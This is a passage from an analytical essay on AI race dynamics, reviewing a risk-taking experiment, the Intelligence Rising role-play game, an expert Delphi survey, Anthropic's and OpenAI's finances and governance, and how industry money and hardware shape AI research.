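The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence that falling behind makes people take more risks is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant if the regression leaves out what players did in the first round (p = 0.113). For players who had just played Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those in the lead more likely to play it again. Position is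 also hard to separate from temperament, because the only way to get ahead in this game is to play Unsafe more often than the opponent. Earlier contest experiments found that people took more risks when their chance of winning was low, so the idea is plausible, but this experiment adds little support for it.

People who opened with Unsafe were also more likely to play it later. Their odds of doing so were about 1.3 times as high as other people's. After adjusting for recent moves and race position, the ratio falls to 1.2 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. An opening move can't be a reaction to the opponent. It might reflect temperament, or the player might have noticed how much a half-step lead was worth.

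These exploratory findings are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. Researchers who look for patterns after seeing their data will find some that arose by chance, and an ordinary significance test doesn't account for how many they tried. The result about falling behind is the kind that often disappears when someone repeats a study. The response to the opponent is more believable, partly because people also tend to copy each other in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. But it is still a correlation, since each move depends on all of both players' earlier moves. Pairing people with a programmed opponent that moved at random would be a better test.

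The experiment also leaves out much of what makes an AI race worrying. Everyone had one rival and the same prize. Without a comparison group that had no rival, the results can't show that competition made people play Unsafe more often. A setback harmed only the player who had it, and the loser of the race faced no risk, whereas in most of the formal models a disaster hurts everyone. People might be more careful when others could be hurt, or less careful because most of the harm would fall on others.

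### Playing out the race

*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI, has a much richer race but far less experimental control. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. Each turn, a team can invent and take two policy actions, choose where to direct its AI research, and keep some of this secret. A facilitator decides the results, often by rolling dice.

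*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of three facilitators who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Most games had 8 to 12 players. Four were for groups from AI companies, seven were for think tanks or other non-profits, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk. Many of the others were for students. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

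When research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. As they neared the most advanced AI in the game, they tended to leave safety research until the end or try to get governments to share its cost. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In a few games, the parties agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly. Facilitators then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one chose not to.

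In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly gave the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to delay because of safety concerns. No team chose to delay, though many of the players knew about those concerns before the game.

This is weak evidence that racing causes people to neglect safety. The facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and then wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also exchanged lessons along the way, so their recollections are not independent. Most importantly, Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. Racing was therefore the expected result, and there are no games under different rules to compare it with. A team that declined to delay also risked nothing real, and may have wanted to see how the game would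 end.

The games are more useful for finding possibilities that a modeller might miss. For instance, players thought of hacking the leader and attacking its data centres. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a weak team can gamble on less safety but can't take either of these actions.

### What experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 types of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe AI.

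For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so it could fall far short of human extinction.

Experts gave competitive dynamics a mean severity of 3.49 if governments and organisations carried on as they were, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they put the chance of competitive dynamics causing a catastrophe at 16.6%, falling to about 7% if governments and organisations took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. The chances for the other two risks fell from about 21% to only 12%, which may mean that experts think racing is easier to mitigate. However, the survey didn't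 specify the measures, so experts may have imagined different ones.

The experts disagreed a good deal, which the average does not show. The reported range of 12.0% to 21.6% is the uncertainty in the average, not the spread of individual answers. Saeri and colleagues say experts "diverge sharply" over the probability of catastrophe. They tested for consensus on who was vulnerable and who was responsible, but not on severity. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often.

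A survey like this can show that many informed people take racing seriously and what reasons they give, but not how often racing leads to disaster. The experts did not have proven records of forecasting, and earlier research suggests that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. People who are worried about AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about its risks.

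We also shouldn't treat the experts' views as independent confirmation of the theory. Some of them cited race pressure and the advantages of moving first, the same ideas that are in the formal models. The researchers also overlap. Saeri led the session that gathered the facilitators' recollections of *Intelligence Rising*, and Han is one of the Delphi study's many authors.

### How well the formal models hold up

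The behavioral evidence best supports the models in which developers respond to each other. Participants in the experiment tended to answer Safe with Safe and Unsafe with Unsafe, much as Fudenberg and Koh's firms respond to a breach by racing. This gives some reason to hope that if one developer slows down, its rival might too, but only in a race between two, where Gan's model also predicts this response. The secret breaches in *Intelligence Rising* fit Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, although the facilitator had offered each team the chance to cheat.

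There is less evidence for Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that weak teams gamble. The experiment gives it only fragile support. Second-placed teams in the role-playing game showed similar desperation when they attacked, but the game's rules made winning the goal.

People played Unsafe equally often at 60% and 90%, which is the result hardest to reconcile with the models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concluded that the size of a catastrophe doesn't deter racing, but its argument doesn't apply here because it depends on rivals sharing the danger. Each participant in the experiment could reduce a private risk by playing Safe. More likely, people didn't calculate very carefully for a £2 prize. Executives have far more at stake and more time to think, but if they are also insensitive to the size of a risk, making companies bear more of the harm they cause would improve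 safety less than the models imply.

Neither the experiment nor the role-playing game systematically varied the number of rivals or the value of winning, the two factors that drive the most alarming results in the models. A larger version of the experiment could vary both by running races with two, three or five players and different prizes. It could also make one player's setback wipe out everyone's earnings.

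## How capital and revenue set the pace

Unlike people in the race experiment, who needed only some spare time to take part, a frontier developer has to pay for enormous amounts of computing before it has a model to sell. Most of the money comes from investors and lenders, who provide it because they expect the developer to grow. That expectation gives the developer a reason to hurry even if its managers don't care about beating competitors.

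### From computing to revenue and back again

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. Developers also need computing power to run finished models for customers. Renting it at short notice costs much more than committing to it years ahead, so developers have to bet on how much they will sell.

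Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that the company had commitments of about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the rate of its third quarter. Equal instalments would come to about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of its current revenue. For the industry as a whole, Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion over five years.

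Google can pay for much of its computing with advertising revenue, but Anthropic and OpenAI need outside capital. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it above OpenAI for the first time (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026). In November, it sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion on hand. The pressure to raise more comes from the purchases it has committed to make.

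Some of the investors are also suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each own part of Anthropic and sell it computing, according to Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. The chip maker Broadcom lends Anthropic money for chip rent, and the 9% interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. At that rate, a debt doubles in about eight years if the borrower repays nothing. If a delayed model made Anthropic miss a revenue target, the company could lose funding as well as sales.

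A developer has to promise growth to attract capital on this scale. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up AI research, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Mills argues that Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations press them to keep releasing better models. This is plausible, but Mills does not identify any release that came out earlier because of investors, so the revenue targets are firmer evidence.

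Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly. The first row below comes from subtracting the second quarter from the company's half-year totals.

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier, but the company returned to a loss. It attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion, so its revenue covered its other running costs, including computing.

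Growth like this encourages the next round of spending. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between two versions of the filing a week apart. Later revenue has to cover such commitments, and a developer that stopped releasing models for a year would still owe rent on its chips.

### Will there be only a few winners?

Investors have some reason to think that a few developers will take most of the profits. Training a model costs the same whether one customer uses it or a million do, so the developer with the most customers can best afford a bigger model next time. If AI also speeds up AI research, a small lead could help a developer gain a larger one. An investor who believes this will pay a lot for a share of the leader and very little for a share of the company in fourth place. That gives developers a prize to race for, like the one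 in Gan's model.

Customers seem to stay with their suppliers. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning the customers it had a year earlier, including those who have since left, now spend about nine times as much in total. But this figure doesn't measure what they spend with rivals. Suppose a customer spent its whole AI budget of $1 million with Anthropic last year, and this year splits $18 million equally between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's retention for that customer is 900%, even though its share of the customer's AI spending has fallen from 100% to 50%.

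When a market grows fast enough, a leader can keep its customers and still lose its lead, because most of the spending is new. This seems to have happened to OpenAI. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Only 11% had switched suppliers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Yet Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of the business market had dropped from 50% in 2023 to 25%, behind Anthropic's 32%.

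Anthropic may then have had a similar experience. Its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes this to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's, while noting claims that demand is seasonal. No company could have kept growing by 144% a quarter for long.

Falling prices are also evidence against a permanent winner. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that running a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure on prices because they can be cheaper. But Menlo found in mid-2025 that their share of businesses' AI work had fallen from 19% to 13% in six months.

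A lead in AI therefore looks valuable but short-lived. This weakens the case for one enormous, lasting prize, which is the strongest incentive to race in Gan's model. But a company may still hurry even if it expects no final victory, because it has long-term bills and needs a new model to pay them if last year's soon sells for a fraction of its original price.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

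Long before it listed its shares, Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic told investors in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its board must balance their financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and with the company's purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The listing kept that duty in place but changed who can enforce it and who chooses the board.

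Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets only shareholders sue directors for failing to strike this balance, so people who own no shares can't sue on these grounds even if an AI model harms them. Shareholders normally need 2% of the shares, which would have cost more than $19 billion at Anthropic's valuation in May. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, so many more people can now afford to bring such a case. They would probably struggle to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal stake in it.

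The new shareholders have little say over the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the directors. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares could fill one of the seven board seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Now outside investors can't elect a director if the founders vote together against them.

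The trust is less secure than its majority suggests, since Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trust's designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that they had also let a large enough majority of shareholders check its power from the beginning, and that the majority required would grow over time.

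As a listed company, Anthropic must also publish its results every quarter and tell investors what might hurt their investment. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks in a 335-page filing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the company told the public little about the risks to everyone else. Securities law requires the filing to cover those risks only if they might cost shareholders money.

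Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of Anthropic's public purpose. But demand was strong. As of November 17, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, and a day later it set the price at $83 for 980 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). Perhaps investors expected the public purpose to cost them little. The founders can outvote shareholders, so investors will now influence the company mostly by choosing whether to buy more shares. Those choices move the share price, which affects how cheaply Anthropic can raise more capital and how much its employees' shares are worth.

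Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic, days after first filing to go public, suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model would predict both the company's openness to a coordinated slowdown and its unwillingness to slow down alone.

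### What a board may put before profit

Directors of an ordinary company can do some good at shareholders' expense, but they have much less freedom when someone offers to buy it. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, Gadinis says, the offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests against the price.

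The law lets directors of a public benefit corporation sacrifice profit but rarely requires them to. They also have wide freedom to decide what counts as a public benefit. The few publicly traded companies of this kind, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the software developer Veeva Systems, are far smaller than Anthropic. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

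OpenAI began with a stronger arrangement. Its nonprofit board controlled the business and owed its duty to the mission, so it could legally put the mission ahead of investors' returns. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. The board had the legal right to act, but it depended on employees who could quit and investors who could withhold money.

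That episode was more about who held power at OpenAI than about a conflict between safety and profit. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal, found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

OpenAI's business also became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint its directors. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. A foundation committee can also halt a model's release. On paper, this protects safety better than Anthropic's duty to balance, which always requires directors to give some weight to shareholders' returns. Neither company's present structure has yet been tested in a public confrontation like the one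 in 2023.

Legal scholars have doubts about both OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School about "mission guardians", people inside a for-profit company who can override its investors. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's have ever had them, and three cases can't settle much. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's ended in a bitter public conflict with its parent company. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey, also argues that the structures at OpenAI and Anthropic may be poorly equipped to ensure safety.

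### Harms that the market does not price

Even a board that is free to put safety first needs a reason to. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), presents the market-failure argument that companies have too little reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or fall on third parties. This is the hazard externality discussed earlier, applied to everyday harms as well as catastrophes.

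If a criminal uses a chatbot to write convincing scam messages, for example, the developer's customer is the criminal rather than the victim. Each victim may lose too little money to investigate, and few could trace the message to a particular model. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on how common and severe such harms are is still limited, which makes it even harder to hold a developer to account. When a harm is slower, such as people gradually losing the ability to make their own decisions, the managers responsible may have sold their shares before anyone measures the damage.

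Companies do make some effort to reduce these harms. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The argument is only that companies will do less than would be best for society. This is hard to check, because nobody knows how much safety work would be best, and most of what companies do is voluntary.

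### When safety pays

Business customers are probably the strongest commercial force for safety. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over a year, and about 250 that each brought in more than $10 million. Buyers of that size can test a model thoroughly and take their next contract elsewhere if it leaks data or makes costly mistakes. But as in Tsoy's model, they pay for protection against their own losses. A bank wants a model that won't mislead its customers, but has less reason to care whether the same model helps a stranger attack a power station.

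A disaster could also damage a company's reputation and frighten off customers who had nothing to do with it. Kreps observes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models used to answer almost anything and have become much more cautious. She wonders whether the companies will loosen these limits as they face more competition, including from open Chinese models. AI companies also partly share a reputation. According to Ortutay, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could hurt Anthropic's business. Each company therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but can't fully protect itself through its own care.

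A company can even lose customers by showing restraint. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

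Insurance rewards safety when insurers charge careful companies less. They need data on enough past losses to estimate the risk, and enough money to pay claims. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers can therefore price the risk of a chatbot giving bad advice much more easily than the risk of the disasters that most worry safety researchers. Legal liability has a similar limit, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

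### The direction of innovation

So far the question has been whether markets make AI development too fast and safety work too scarce. The economist Daron Acemoglu, a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, argues more broadly in *Distorted Innovation* (2023) that markets can push innovation in the wrong direction as well as at the wrong rate. Companies choose projects based on what they can earn, and some kinds of innovation let them keep much more of the value they create, or ignore much more of the harm, than others.

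Suppose a developer can afford only one of two projects that cost the same. Software to automate office work would earn the developer 10 units and be worth 12 to society. A method for detecting deception by AI models would earn it 2 and be worth 40, mostly to people who would never pay for it. The developer chooses the office software. A tax that halved its earnings from both projects would leave it 5 from the software and 1 from the detection method, so it might invest less but would still prefer the project that is worth less to society.

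Whether slowing AI down would make it safer depends partly on what drives safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves by itself while the firms wait. If safety research instead depends on what companies can earn from it, a rule that slowed all AI research equally would slow safety research too. Governments would then need to pay for the neglected safety research or require companies to do it, and they might choose badly.

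Acemoglu combined evidence from earlier studies with rough estimates of externalities and profit margins, and found that the distortions could be large in industrial automation, health care and energy. He called this evidence suggestive, and the estimates do not cover frontier AI. In frontier AI, the distortion could be smaller for safety work that also makes a product more reliable, because customers will pay for reliability. It is likely to be largest for work on dangers that no customer has yet encountered.

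## How company money and computing hardware steer research

Companies shape their own research when they choose the more profitable of two projects. They can also influence what people elsewhere study, because they employ many AI researchers, fund some university work, own most of the large computers and decide which of their findings to publish. Much of the best-known evidence on this dates from 2020 to 2023, and parts of it are now out of date.

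### Who employs the researchers

According to Brookings, an American think tank, universities and companies divided AI research between them for decades, until a few companies with more data, computing and talent came to dominate the field. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported that 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to work for companies in 2004, and almost 70% did by 2020. A Financial Times article on the study, reposted on Slashdot as *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*, also reported that company hiring of AI faculty had grown eightfold since 2006.

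Pay is an obvious reason. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that a postdoctoral researcher earns about $50,000 a year and a star researcher more than $30 million. Both figures are rough, and the higher one is based on news reports about very few people.

The flow of AI researchers into companies may since have slowed. According to a summary of Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the new PhDs took jobs in academia instead of industry. That may refer only to the additional graduates, in which case most of the others could still be joining companies.

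Companies and universities tend to study different things, so who employs researchers affects which questions they choose. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) used several measures to track the variety of research in a collection of preprints (papers posted online before formal review). Variety grew while deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) was spreading into new uses, then levelled off and perhaps began to fall. Companies specialised in the hardware and infrastructure for larger deep learning systems, and paid less attention to health and to ethical and legal questions. Smaller academic institutions seemed to be preserving some of the variety.

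A field can narrow in this sense even while every topic in it grows. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers on each of ten topics, and some years later publishes 8,200 on one of them and 200 on each of the other nine. Those nine topics have each doubled, but their combined share of the field has fallen from 90% to 18%. Whether that is a loss depends on whether 200 papers are enough to find out if a neglected idea is any good.

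Klinger and colleagues also found that company papers tended to receive more citations, even after they allowed for topic. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports a citation gap in newer data between five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. From January 2020 to March 2025, the universities published more than twice as many papers on generative AI, but their papers averaged 22 citations each, compared with 78 for the companies' papers. So companies can steer a field towards their topics without publishing most of its papers.

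### Who pays for university research

Companies also fund researchers they don't employ. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's earlier funding of science. It argues that the money serves four purposes in both cases: making the company look socially responsible, influencing the events and decisions of universities, influencing what individual scientists plan to study, and finding academics who are receptive to the company's views.

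A company can steer research without demanding a particular result. If it funds ten of a hundred proposals, it can choose the questions it likes, and researchers who want money next year will notice which ones it chose. Public money only partly frees researchers from this influence. In 2021, American government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion.

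The tobacco comparison is more useful for explaining how company funding could influence research than for estimating how much it does. Tobacco companies were defending a product they had reason to know was deadly, whereas much of what technology companies fund is ordinary computer science. A direct test would compare researchers who won company grants with those who narrowly missed them, and check whether their topics became more different over time.

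Counting joint papers is easier but less informative. Klinger and colleagues found that companies worked actively with the most prestigious universities. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between the two groups they studied, although people constantly moved from one to the other. An older study cited in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) found such collaboration rarer in AI than in other parts of computer science. These counts could miss most of the effect of company money, because a grant can change a professor's plans without making anyone at the company a co-author.

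Another approach is to look at what researchers say they care about. Birhane and colleagues did this for 100 highly cited machine learning papers from two leading conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's thesis, explains that they annotated more than 3,500 sentences with the values each one appealed to. Two people annotated 40% of the papers, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If chance alone would have made them agree half the time, they agreed about 80% of the time.

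Performance was the most common value. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that 87% of the papers in an early version of the study appealed to it. Generalisation, efficiency and novelty were also common. But a university researcher without company funding might care about performance just as much, so the result describes the field's values but doesn't explain where they came from.

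*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) automates the annotation of research values. It covers far more of computer science than earlier work, but it analyzes only abstracts and leaves the link between values and funding to future research.

### Who owns the computers

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson used the number of parameters (adjustable values) in a model as a rough measure of computing power. By 2021, companies' image recognition models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. Companies' share of the largest AI models of all kinds rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

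Universities have since almost stopped producing leading AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 95 notable models released in 2025, of which 87 came from companies, five from collaborations between companies and universities, and one from a university alone. Epoch AI chose the models by hand, partly for advancing the state of the art, so the count is weak evidence about smaller academic work.

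*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) attributes much of the gap to money, but also to skill. Running thousands of chips together requires specialised engineers, and many leading company research groups belong to cloud providers that already employ them. The divide may be smaller in China, where research organisations produced a notable share of the large models trained outside industry.

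Researchers now also need computing for AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as writing code and running experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's own researchers use them. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At that rate, 21 days of use would cost as much as a postdoc's annual salary, and 250 working days would cost $600,000. A university group of ten would need $6 million a year to match that spending, before paying for the computers on which it trains its own models.

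The figure values the agents at OpenAI's list prices, which are roughly what an outsider would pay. OpenAI presumably pays less to run them. The figure also measures use, so it includes tasks the agents failed. Still, the barrier is rising quickly. Fortune (2026) put the equivalent figure for mid-August at just over $600, a quarter as much, and *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) found a similar pace.

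OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they valued the agents. The median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means that six people with agents are as valuable as ten without, so a university group without agents competes at that disadvantage.

Researchers outside the large AI companies can partly get around the cost of computing. The price of a given level of capability falls fast, so a university can often afford last year's agents, and many good research questions need little computing. Careful work can also replace some computing. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, after its developers pruned and curated the training data.

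But researchers won't try such a route unless they believe it can work. Nur Ahmed told the Financial Times that many of the researchers the team spoke to "had abandoned certain research trajectories because they feel they cannot compete".

### The hardware lottery

The kind of hardware available affects which research succeeds, as does the amount. Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase of *The Hardware Lottery* for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is neural networks, which lost out at first and won later.

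Most of the ideas needed for deep neural networks existed decades before the networks worked well. Backpropagation calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error so that training can correct it. Hooker dates it to 1963, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Researchers had designed deep networks for images by 1982 and trained them with backpropagation by 1989.

Neural network researchers lacked a suitable chip. Running a neural network mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 takes a billion small multiplications, and because no entry in the answer depends on any other, a machine could work out thousands of entries at once. The standard processor ran its instructions one after another and exchanged data with its memory through a single channel. It handled varied, complicated instructions well but was too slow for networks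 with many layers.

Chip makers had little reason to build anything other than general-purpose processors. These improved so predictably that a specialised chip, which cost tens of millions of dollars and took two or three years to develop, could soon fall behind them. Most of the specialised AI machines that companies built in the 1980s suited symbolic AI, in which programmers write down knowledge as logical rules, rather than the rival approach, neural networks. The favourite programming languages of the time also suited symbolic AI, so students who wanted to work on neural networks lacked good tools as well as fast chips.

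Video games then created a market for a different kind of chip, the graphics processor, which performs the same simple calculation many times in parallel. Multiplying grids of numbers requires the same kind of work, and in the 2000s researchers began using these chips to train neural networks. Hooker illustrates the difference with a Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in 2012. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

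Chip makers responded to this success by designing new chips around the multiplication that neural networks need. This is lock-in, in which an early technical choice persists because later investment was built around it. Hooker gives capsule networks as an example of a design that lock-in may have held back. They were introduced in 2017 to fix weaknesses in standard image networks, such as difficulty with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips and Google's own AI chips.

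The history of neural networks is good evidence that hardware can hold back a valuable idea for decades. Dafoe points out that the breakthrough had to wait for cheap computing, but the computing also had to be the right kind, and gamers paid for its development. The evidence that hardware is holding back something better today is much weaker. Capsule networks might have disappointed on any chip, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

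Hooker also doubted in 2020 that making networks ever larger would keep producing gains, but so far it has. OpenAI's agents, which run on large neural networks, now complete 46% of the research tasks they are given that would take a person two to four hours. That weakens the case that the hardware lottery led researchers to a poor approach, but it also strengthens the field's lock-in to existing hardware. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia's chips supply more than 60% of the world's AI computing, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. Anyone whose idea needs a very different chip has to compete for money and factory time with products that already have buyers.

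### What companies publish

Outsiders can build on a company's findings only if they can see those findings. Strauss and colleagues found signs that research groups published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and the fall was particularly steep at Google DeepMind. They cite press reports that DeepMind might be holding papers back for competitive reasons. However, DeepMind had also taken over Google's Gemini product, which probably left its staff less time to write papers. Output also fell at Microsoft and three of the universities studied. Commercial secrecy doesn't easily explain a fall at a university, so part of the drop may have another cause, such as gaps in the records of recent papers.

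In 2020, about as many notable AI models came with open-source training code as without any training code. In 2025, developers withheld the code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training time for several of their largest models.

This limits what outsiders can study. Someone who can only send a model prompts can measure how often it gives false answers, but can't trace them to the training that produced them. Researchers who want to study training must use models whose developers share more, and those models may not behave like the most capable ones. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) attributes both this loss of openness and the narrowing of research topics to industry's dominance. Hooker notes that chip companies have long guarded their research closely because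 a leak could ruin them. AI companies used to publish much as universities do, but they now have similar reasons for secrecy.

### How much safety research there is, and on what

Strauss and colleagues also measured how much of the published research concerns safety. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI and picked out possible safety papers by keyword. A language model then checked these and sorted them into eight subjects by title and abstract, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. When a paper came from several institutions, they divided credit among the institutions in proportion to the number of authors from each.

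By this measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so companies don't publish proportionally less on safety. But the definition is broad. Its category for alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend, includes making it functional and helpful, which customers would pay for anyway. The share of papers also doesn't show what share of staff, computing or money goes to safety.

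Companies focused on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before release. They published little on policy and governance or on how products in use affect people, and almost nothing on the safety of AI agents. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

A separate keyword search covered eight areas where AI products could cause harm when used. The table shows the number of papers in six of these areas, and the rate per 1,000 generative AI papers to adjust for the universities' larger output.

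| Area | Company papers | University papers | Companies, per 1,000 | Universities, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
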